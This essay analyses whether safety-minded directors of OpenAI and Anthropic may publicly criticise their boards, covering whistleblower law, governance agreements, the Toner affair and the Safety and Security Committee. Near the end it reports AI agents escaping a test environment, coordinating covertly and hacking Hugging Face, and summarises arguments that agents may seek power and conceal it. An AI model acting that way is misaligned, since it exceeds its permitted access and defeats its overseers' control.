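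Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal equivalent, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to the authorities or within their company. An outside director does not obviously belong to any of these groups.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is far more generous. It expressly covers members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory body, including non-executive members. To be protected, they must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that it concerns a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself.

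The directive also protects some people who go public. Ordinarily, a whistleblower must first report to the authorities, either directly or after reporting internally, and may go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time. The authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases. She may skip these steps if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. She may also skip them if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because evidence could be destroyed.

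Scovell's proposal has no comparable exception for emergencies. If a company were about to release a dangerous model in breach of the AI Act, a director could not wait six months for an answer. Still, the directive protects reports of breaches of law, not complaints that the board exercised poor judgment. It also works through the national laws of EU member states, so it may not protect a director of an American company.

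### Resigning over a disagreement

A director of a company listed in the United States can also make a disagreement public by resigning over it. Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, requires the company to disclose that a director has resigned over a disagreement about its "operations, policies or practices" if an executive officer knows of the disagreement. The company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director has written about her departure.

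Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist on the board of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, used this rule in 2006. A director had been leaking to the press, and the company's chairman had ordered an investigation. The investigators obtained telephone records by pretending to be other people, a practice called pretexting. Perkins resigned, and Hewlett-Packard announced his departure on a Form 8-K on May 22 without disclosing his reason.

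In late July he pressed the company for a fuller disclosure. On August 14 he wrote to the board that he had left only because of the "questionable ethics" and "dubious legality" of how the chairman had run the investigation. Hewlett-Packard refused to amend its filing, so his lawyer notified regulators. The affair became public on September 6 through a new Form 8-K, according to Scovell.

Perkins got his reason for resigning into the public record by insisting that the company meet its own disclosure duty, which is much easier to defend than a leak. But this took more than three months and the help of a lawyer, and he had to be explicit about why he was leaving. A safety director who resigns without stating her objection gives the company little to disclose. If she states it in a letter, she should assume the company will publish the letter, and leave out test results and colleagues' remarks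 that she could not have given to a newspaper.

Scovell points out that resignation rarely changes the decision that prompted it. It also removes a dissenter from a board that may need one. Listed companies must at least disclose such resignations publicly, which is why researchers can study them. Charities have no such rule, and Scovell suggested adding one to Form 990, the annual return they file with the tax authorities. Without it, a director who leaves a charity's board over safety has to explain her reasons herself, and she may still owe the charity confidentiality when she does.

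## What the governing documents of OpenAI and Anthropic require

Under the general law, an organization's own documents largely determine which interests a director must weigh and who can remove her. OpenAI and Anthropic both depart from the usual rules. OpenAI's directors may not consider profit at all when they decide a question of safety. Anthropic's directors must weigh profit against the company's public purpose, but a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of them.

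### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by its charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's full list. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a separate statement of no objection after reviewing the change for more than a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the statement's main terms, which largely match California's.

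The California memorandum is a contract between the attorney general and the charity. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the superior court in San Francisco. It applies only to the parties, so a director who thinks OpenAI has broken it probably cannot sue to enforce it. But it is public, so she can compare OpenAI's conduct with it in an article without revealing anything confidential.

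### A written duty to the mission

In paragraph 5, OpenAI promises that the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, "the Mission, and the public beneficiaries." They must "act in support and furtherance of the Mission" and, separately, act with loyalty and care. The first requirement is very close to a duty of obedience, though it is not called that.

The paragraph gives a public critic only limited support. It lists the nonprofit, the mission and the public without ranking them, so a colleague who thinks the director's article hurt the nonprofit can cite the same sentence against her. It also ties the duties to Delaware law, which suggests that it restates duties directors already had. If so, the Delaware Supreme Court's standard from the Kirby case still applies, and it requires the people who control a charity to protect its assets as well as advance its goals.

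Those assets consist mostly of OpenAI stock. At the restructuring, the foundation received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed and might bias its decisions about releasing models. So even a director who sits only on the charity's board serves an institution that gains financially when the company does.

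She may also have to argue about what the mission is. Paragraph 3 keeps the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. In a press release, Delaware's Department of Justice describes the mission as making sure everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence, and counts its "safe development and distribution" as part of that. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the restructuring, accuses OpenAI of dropping explicit references to safety from its mission. If a colleague told her that safety was no longer part of the mission, she could quote Delaware's description, though a press release carries less weight than the certificate.

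### The rule against considering profit

A PBC's directors ordinarily balance stockholders' returns against other interests. But Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI's PBC to have a provision in its certificate under which its board considers "only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." The rule also covers everything members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role.

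The paragraph relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which leaves the management of a company to its board unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Because the rule is in the certificate, investors buy their shares subject to it. A stockholder who complains that the board delayed a profitable model for safety reasons has a weak case if the certificate requires the board to disregard stockholders' profits.

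The rule might also help a director who sits on both boards and publicly calls the testing of a new model inadequate. At an ordinary company, her colleagues could accuse her of harming the stockholders. At OpenAI, she could answer that the certificate forbids her from considering stockholders' returns on a safety question. Her colleagues would reply that the rule governs the board's decisions, and that talking to a reporter isn't one. That is probably the better reading of the text, though it would oddly require her to ignore the share price when voting on the test and protect it when discussing the same test in public.

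Outside safety and security, the usual balance applies to the company's directors. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering other subjects on which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. If the company lobbied against a state law that would require outside testing of AI models, a director who sits only on the charity's board could judge the lobbying purely by the mission. A director on both boards could do so only if the lobbying counted as a safety issue. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would, because OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security," an omission that Not For Private Gain (2026) later criticized.

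### The powers of the Safety and Security Committee

The committee, described in paragraphs 9 to 11, belongs to the nonprofit and oversees how the company develops and releases its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about safety. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was chair when OpenAI signed the memorandum and still is.

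Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, an internal group recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates, not the committee, then makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) distinguishes having a legal right to intervene from using it. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, so it has used its power at least occasionally.

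This power weakens one argument for going to the press, because a majority of the committee can stop the release of a model it thinks is dangerous. A member who voted for a release and then publicly attacked it would be in a particularly awkward position. An outvoted member or a nonprofit director who is not on the committee has a better reason to speak, since neither can stop a release alone.

The chair has the simplest duty of loyalty at OpenAI because he is not a director of the company, so he does not owe its stockholders a director's duties. But he probably has more confidential information than any other outside director. Paragraph 10 therefore leaves him relatively free to give an opinion but makes it hard for him to support it with what he knows.

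Two unpublished documents make this even harder. The committee gets its authority from a written resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024. The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant contract terms. If the contract required the committee's approval before engineers used a new model inside the company, and they skipped this step, a director could recognize the breach but could not explain it to a reporter without revealing the contract.

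The safety director could take an undisclosed breach to California's attorney general. Under paragraph 9, his office must receive the contract and any material amendment to it. The nonprofit must also give him advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. He can therefore check her complaint against the terms, which newspaper readers cannot do. This is a strong practical reason to go to him first.

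### What the memorandum leaves out

None of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs deals with directors' public statements, and Delaware's summary does not mention them. A director therefore would not break the agreement merely by criticizing OpenAI, but the omission does not give her permission to do so, because her ordinary duties of loyalty and confidentiality still apply.

Paragraph 16 commits OpenAI to "robust corporate governance guidelines," which could contain a restriction, since a company might well put a rule about talking to the press in such a document. Under paragraph 7, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend its guidelines, so a new ban on public criticism would need approval from a board that owes its duties to the mission.

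The memorandum creates one regular opportunity to raise concerns outside the organization. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. A dissenter on that committee can describe her disagreement at these meetings, although OpenAI helps set the agenda. Other directors have no scheduled meeting, but the memorandum doesn't stop them from writing to the office.

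### The problem of overlapping boards

The nonprofit controls the company mainly through its exclusive power to appoint the company's directors and its power to remove them. But almost all of the nonprofit's board members are also directors of the company. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Kolter was the only exception. Not For Private Gain argued that if directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power over appointments is "effectively meaningless."

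California and Delaware knew about the overlap and addressed it partly through paragraph 14, which requires at least one nonprofit director besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. OpenAI met that requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is also a nonvoting observer on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts two such directors out of 11 and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent. That conclusion fairly describes the numbers but doesn't allege a breach, because the attorneys general asked for only two.

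Paragraph 21 requires annual training for directors who sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, so that they understand "that their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests." That wording is too broad for the company's board, which must still consider stockholders on matters other than safety and security. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training. Not For Private Gain asks whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. A director planning to criticize the company would have good reason to ask the same, because the company's lawyers represent the company.

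Directors may also have business ties that training cannot remove. Not For Private Gain states that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

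The critics have less evidence about how the directors have behaved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule on safety decisions, partly because of this incident. The incident is good evidence of poor containment, but it does not show that any director put profit first. Not For Private Gain acknowledges not knowing whether the SSC had heard about earlier failures. The paper also objects to testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so his remark may not reflect how he sees the committee, but "grantmaking organization" is a strange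 description of a charity that can halt a product.

The attorneys general have answered mainly by promising to enforce the terms. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said his office would keep "a close eye on OpenAI." Jennings said hers was "not shy to go into the courtroom" and described the resulting structure as one that "requires primacy for safety and security." According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Bonta's office has since announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has responded to the concern about overlap chiefly by appointing Christiano, but nine of the 11 directors still have duties to both organizations.

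Directors of a Delaware company ordinarily cannot remove a colleague, but at OpenAI nearly the same people can meet as the nonprofit's board and vote a critic off the company's board. They would have to use that power for the mission, so removing her to protect the share price would be hard to defend. Her removal would be much easier to defend if the majority said it could no longer work with her, as the bishop's case in Delaware showed.

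Stockholders can also remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the nonprofit may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow shareholdings and the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would be needed to remove her. Investors are therefore unlikely to remove a single critic unless the nonprofit agrees or she has angered almost all of them.

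### Anthropic's balancing duty

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no parent charity. Its stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, the company has a PBC's usual duty to balance that purpose with other interests. The summary on the prospectus's cover mentions no exception for safety.

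Delaware's statute on PBCs gives directors wide freedom to strike this balance. Under section 365, a director satisfies her duties if her decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. She owes no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Under section 367, only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

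A safety director at Anthropic therefore has a weaker legal argument than one at OpenAI. If her colleagues release a model because a delay would cost billions of dollars, she can say that they gave money too much weight, but not that they were wrong to consider it. The same duty requires her to weigh lost sales before she criticizes the company in public, though she may reasonably decide that the public benefit outweighs them.

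### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust partly offsets this weakness. It holds a single share of Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers' account in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this power growing gradually from one of five directors to three. The board now has seven seats, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined.

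The trust's majority on Anthropic's board is less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust elects three directors directly and other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that director only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot make the directors' everyday decisions. If the trustees disagree with the board, he said, they have to replace directors, and "they may not be able to remove a majority."

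The seven founders hold the other large block of power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company they own holds one Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. The trust's share has no expiration date, but the Class F share disappears once the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days.

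Employees will have Class E stock, which carries a vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The trust's membership in October 2026 gives some support to this view. The trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security institute, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty.

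A director whom the trust elects directly is still unusually well protected, because neither the founders nor angry public investors can vote her out. But she does not represent the trust on the board, and she has the same balancing duty as the founders' directors. Her powers over safety are also less clear than those of OpenAI's committee. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate leaving decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board.

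A trustee is not a director, and her duties come from the trust agreement. The trust's stated aim is to help ensure a responsible balance between profit and the public benefit, not to put safety first. In early October, loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. A few days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, also described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Those terms presumably determine whether a trustee may criticize the company in public.

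When Anthropic announced an earlier trustee, it explained that trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. They therefore learn things that outsiders do not. The company must notify them in advance of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Even if the agreement lets a trustee speak freely, she would have to separate her opinions from that information. Her colleagues could also ask why she went to a newspaper when the trust could replace directors.

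### What the November 2026 listing adds

Anthropic completed its sale of shares on November 20 at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The new stockholders have little say over the board. They share 49.9 percent of the general vote with other holders of the same stock, including the founders, and have no vote on the trust's directors. But they can sell their shares, so a safety director's public criticism could now lower the share price within minutes, and her colleagues will find it much easier to estimate the harm in dollars.

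The new stockholders also gain a way to enforce the balancing duty. An investor with $2 million in stock could sue the directors for neglecting safety or for giving up too much profit for it. At $83 a share, that stake is about 24,000 shares, a tiny fraction of the 1.127 billion in the offering. The court would still judge the directors by section 365's lenient standard.

Gadinis expects a public company to release more information because investors will keep asking for it. This could help a safety director more than any formal right to speak, since she can discuss published test results and admitted failures without leaking anything. If she resigns over a disagreement, the company may have to disclose the reason under Item 5.02.

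Because the trust controls most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. If the trust's nominee for the seventh seat criticizes management, a manager is therefore among those who must consent to her removal. The consent requirement could protect her from the trustees, but the committee might never consent to appointing an outspoken candidate.

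Once the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, Delaware law lets stockholders remove members of such a board only for cause, so a director who criticizes the company could be harder to remove than she is now.

### Duties and removal by seat

| Seat | To whom the duty runs | May profit count on safety matters? | Who can remove her |
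|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, nonprofit board only | The nonprofit, its mission and the public it serves | No | The memorandum contains no rule; probably the other nonprofit directors, under the bylaws |
| OpenAI, both boards | The nonprofit and its mission in one seat; the company in the other | No, in either seat | From the company's board, the nonprofit or two-thirds of stockholders; from the nonprofit's board, probably her fellow directors there |
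| OpenAI, company (PBC) board only | The company and its stockholders, balanced with its mission and the people it affects | No | The nonprofit, or two-thirds of stockholders |
| Anthropic, director chosen by the trust | The company and its stockholders, balanced with its public benefit and the people it affects | Yes, as one interest among several | The trust; for one seat, only with the nominating committee's consent |
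| Anthropic, trustee | The trust's purpose of helping the company balance its goals responsibly | Yes, as part of that balance, though she has no financial stake herself | Unclear without the trust agreement; trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees |

A director who sits only on OpenAI's nonprofit board can make the strongest argument that criticizing the organization over safety is loyal, but her colleagues can probably vote her out. A director whom Anthropic's trust elects directly must give some weight to profit, but she can keep her seat after publishing an unwelcome article as long as the trustees support her.

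## What OpenAI's directors said in public, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's agreement with California does not mention directors' public statements, so the best available evidence of what the organization tolerates is what its directors have said publicly and what happened afterward. The best-documented case is the paper Helen Toner co-wrote in October 2023, while she was on the board.

### What Toner's paper was about

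*Decoding Intentions* is mostly about governments. Toner and her co-authors asked how officials can tell whether a country or company is sincere about developing AI responsibly, and recommended looking for costly signals. CSET, the Georgetown center that published the paper, defines these in its summary as statements or actions that will harm the sender if he backs down. For example, a government sends a costly signal when it publicly commits to testing its AI models, because breaking the commitment would embarrass it. Of the paper's three case studies, one covers military AI and another covers governments' promises to build human rights and privacy into the technology.

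In the case study on companies, Toner and her co-authors compared two attempts to appear careful. OpenAI had published a "system card," a report on the risks of its GPT-4 model, alongside the model. They wrote that researchers had received the card well, but that it had been less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had rushed to catch up with ChatGPT, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. Toner and her co-authors also listed other complaints about OpenAI's products, such as copyright disputes and the working conditions of the people who labeled its data.

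They wrote that Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product, and that giving up revenue by waiting made its commitment to safety more believable. They contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

These passages appear to use only public facts. Toner and her co-authors wrote that OpenAI had not published detailed safety tests for ChatGPT "presumably" because it ran on GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI's customers were already using. They would not have had to guess the reason if they had been passing on board information. Toner has since said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, so she may have had little inside information about it.

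CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios that the research had looked primarily at governments and that "the jury is still out" on how well companies' signals work. He also noted that Altman had often reassured governments by telling them that OpenAI's board could fire him, which Murdick called another costly signal. That signal is less convincing if the directors who are supposed to supervise Altman are not allowed to criticize the company in public.

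Still, an OpenAI director had put her name to a comparison that favored a direct competitor. Readers who knew she was on the board could take it as an insider's judgment, whatever her sources were.

### Altman's objection and the attempt to remove her

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper and set out his objections in an email, which The New York Times saw. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* that Altman complained the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. He did not feel that he and Toner were "on the same page on the damage of all this." Toner defended the paper as academic work on policy.

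The investigation gives his complaint some substance. An outsider's criticism would give FTC lawyers only another opinion, but they might ask a director what she knew, and an opponent in a later lawsuit could quote her. Still, the FTC could read the same public sources she used, and the paper's passages on OpenAI deal with product launches and safety tests, not a data breach. In the lines Al-Sibai quotes, Altman does not explain how the paper would affect the investigation.

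In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of then "lying to other board members" to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The Wall Street Journal similarly reported that some directors compared notes on their conversations with Altman and concluded that he had given one of them the misleading impression that another wanted Toner to leave.

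Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who sat on the board in 2023, testified about the paper in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit. He remembered that Toner had praised Anthropic but could not recall what she had criticized. He had found it "a strange thing for her to do" and, for a board member, "not far from obviously inappropriate." He had talked to Altman about asking her to leave and had supported the idea at least at one point.

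Altman was therefore not the only director who objected, and some of the support for removing Toner was real. That does not refute her account, because Altman could still have misrepresented another director's view. Sutskever is also unlikely to have invented a defense of Altman. Before the board dismissed Altman, Sutskever wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying," and he then voted for the dismissal. He evidently thought that a director who was right about the chief executive could still be wrong to publish such a paper.

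His testimony shows how a colleague reacted, but it is weak evidence that Toner broke a duty. He testified two years later, had forgotten the paper's criticisms, and gave no reason for calling it inappropriate except that he found it strange.

A lawyer for OpenAI also asked Sutskever about Toner's connections. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, as had Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever knew only vaguely about Toner's link to the funder. The lawyer seemed to be suggesting that Toner had a motive to favor Anthropic, which would matter under the duty of loyalty. But the connection is remote, and the lawyer's questions did not identify anything Toner stood to gain. Still, a director who compares her organization with a competitor should expect such questions, and she can prevent some of the suspicion by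 disclosing her connections in the article.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

Because the board dismissed Altman a month after the paper came out, many accounts conflate the two events. The board's stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the decision was about trust, not AI safety (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*). She also denied on X that she and her colleagues had wanted to slow OpenAI down.

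In 2024 she gave examples, including the launch of ChatGPT. According to Transformer, she also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him when he tried to get her off the board. The paper therefore contributed to the dismissal mainly because Altman's reaction to it gave the directors another reason to distrust him.

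In May 2026, jurors in Musk's suit, which they later rejected, watched recorded testimony in which Toner said she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things," as Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that she did not believe Altman when he told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review.

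Sutskever's testimony was less helpful to the old board. He had taken most or all of the screenshots in his memo from Murati and had not checked some of her claims with the people involved. He said the process leading to the dismissal had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

The board's decision to dismiss Altman is little help in judging Toner's paper. Four directors dismissed him together, using a power that belonged to the board, while Toner published the paper as a researcher and used no board power. A mistaken dismissal would not make her paper disloyal, and publishing it might have been unwise even if Altman did mislead the board.

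### Should she have raised it privately or resigned?

In online debates about the affair, Altman's defenders argued that a director gives up the right to criticize the organization publicly in return for her seat. She can still raise concerns with the chief executive, the staff and the other directors, and she can vote. The defenders said she will usually solve more problems that way, because people keep working with a colleague who does not embarrass them. If something is so wrong that the public must know, they argued, she should resign before speaking out.

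Toner's defenders replied that this rule would speed up an organization's drift from its mission, because the directors most attached to the mission would leave. Legislators don't resign every time they lose a vote, and nobody thinks worse of them for publicly explaining why the majority was wrong. The rule is also less universal than its supporters assumed. One participant in the debate, who was joining a nonprofit board, had checked beforehand that he could keep criticizing the organization in public.

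Another argument applied specifically to researchers. If Toner could write about OpenAI only when she had nothing critical to say, readers would have no reason to believe anything favorable she wrote about it. She would then have had to leave OpenAI out of her research, and a study of how AI companies signal their intentions would look odd without the maker of ChatGPT.

Raising a concern privately makes most sense when the board can still do something about it. ChatGPT had been out for almost a year when the paper was published, so Toner had no pending decision to influence in the boardroom, but she was also not warning the public of an imminent danger. Her paper served the mission as good AI policy research ordinarily does, and she could have contributed most of that without evaluating OpenAI herself.

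The paper put Toner's board seat at risk at a bad time. She has said the directors were already considering whether to fire Altman, and her vote was valuable on a board of six. The paper gave Altman an occasion to try to remove her. Toner has complained that the press "way overplayed" the paper, which is probably fair, but a safety director in her position might reasonably have postponed publication for a few months, even if she was entitled to publish.

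### Whether the company's collapse could fit the mission

After the dismissal, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer then warned her that the board's decision might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic. She answered that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission."

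In his deposition, Sutskever described a meeting at which the executive team told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever remembered her putting it even more directly than that. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but in November 2023 his own answer was "definitely 'No.'"

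Toner's reply was sound as a general statement about charities, because the Restatement does not equate a charity's best interests with its survival. If the lawyer meant that a director breaches her duty whenever she endangers the company, he was assuming that her duty was to serve the company.

He could have made a better argument under the duty of care. A director who accepts the loss of the company should have good reason to think the mission will be better off without it. OpenAI's employees would have taken their knowledge with them, perhaps to Microsoft, which had already invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was not controlled by a charity. The same models might then have come from a company with fewer safeguards. If the directors had not thought this through before they fired Altman, they could be criticized for carelessness. Sutskever's remark that the process was rushed suggests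 they may not have thought it through.

Critics later accused Toner of dishonesty because she had also said she did not want the company to fall apart. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus answers that the board could be prepared for the company's collapse without wanting it. The outcome supports him, because when the employees threatened to leave, the directors reinstated Altman, and Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley gave up their seats.

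Toner made the remark in a private meeting, and it became public only when unnamed people described it to The New York Times. It probably harmed her more than the paper did, and a director should not assume that such a remark will stay private. She would have done better to explain at the same time why the mission might survive the company.

### The rival articles in The Economist

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist that went well beyond the 2023 paper. They argued that OpenAI had been the company most likely to succeed at governing itself, but concluded from their experience there that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They wanted governments to regulate AI companies.

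Two sitting directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine on May 30, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the old board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security." They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, and they regretted that Toner kept raising matters the review had settled.

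Marcus thinks Taylor and Summers attacked a claim that nobody had made, since the old board had complained about Altman's candor and never cited an immediate safety problem. He points out that they left out the breakdown in trust mentioned in OpenAI's own summary of the review. According to the same summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Each side can find support in those findings, and because OpenAI published only a summary, outsiders cannot check which side the evidence favors. Altman's openness with the new directors is also poor evidence of how he had treated the old ones, since he had good reason to be careful after November.

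Toner and McCauley had already left the board, as advocates of the resign-first rule recommend, but they still received a public rebuke. In the interviews she gave after she left, Toner revealed what Altman had and had not told the board. That information was nonpublic and may still have been confidential, whereas her paper had disclosed nothing of that kind. Judged by disclosure alone, the interviews are harder to defend than the paper, even though she was still a director when she wrote the paper.

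Taylor and Summers also drew on their boardroom experience when they said Altman had been open with them. A chair has more authority than other directors to speak for a board, so the two cases differ. But a board that lets its members use private experience to praise the chief executive will struggle to explain why a dissenter may never mention her own.

### Zico Kolter and the Safety and Security Committee

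Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, has worked mainly in private. The public learned how the committee had used its powers largely because he had to testify in Musk's suit in 2026. Kolter said that, besides making the two formal requests for delays, the committee had asked many times for information or more data before its final review, and that some of those requests also delayed a model. He said he had met no pushback.

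A chair who can get a delay by asking for one has little reason to go to a newspaper, and publicity might make the company more guarded with him. But outsiders cannot tell from his testimony whether OpenAI takes the committee seriously or the committee asks for little that the company would object to. Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee asked for the delays. It wants OpenAI to publish those details in its annual report on the mission.

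The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a harder test of this approach. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that for several days, OpenAI's employees did not know their models had broken into another company's systems. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. By September, Not For Private Gain still could not find out whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led up to the attack.

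A committee member who thought those decisions were reckless could fairly easily have written so without leaking anything, by citing only OpenAI's own disclosures. According to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on details that OpenAI released, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test on June 27 but advised that stopping the test "was not required." After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, engineers patched it, and three days later they resumed testing OpenAI's models' hacking abilities.

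But she would have had a good reason to wait. The committee was overseeing the investigation, and a member who publicly blamed the engineers in July would have seemed to decide the case before hearing the evidence. That reason weakens once the investigation is over. Even before then, the committee could tell the public in general terms whether it had heard about the earlier failures. People could then ask why it did not step in or, if it had not heard, why the company kept its own safety overseers uninformed.

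### Paul Christiano's statement on joining

Paul Christiano took a very different approach when he joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026. The day he announced it, he posted an essay under his own name, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, "including OpenAI," was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

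His reasoning starts with AI systems taking over AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might have systems that could do this within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take several months to several years. Each generation of these systems would build a better one, and he thought six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. Companies also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If companies build superintelligent systems before solving that problem, he expects people to permanently lose control of the systems, and then most people could die.

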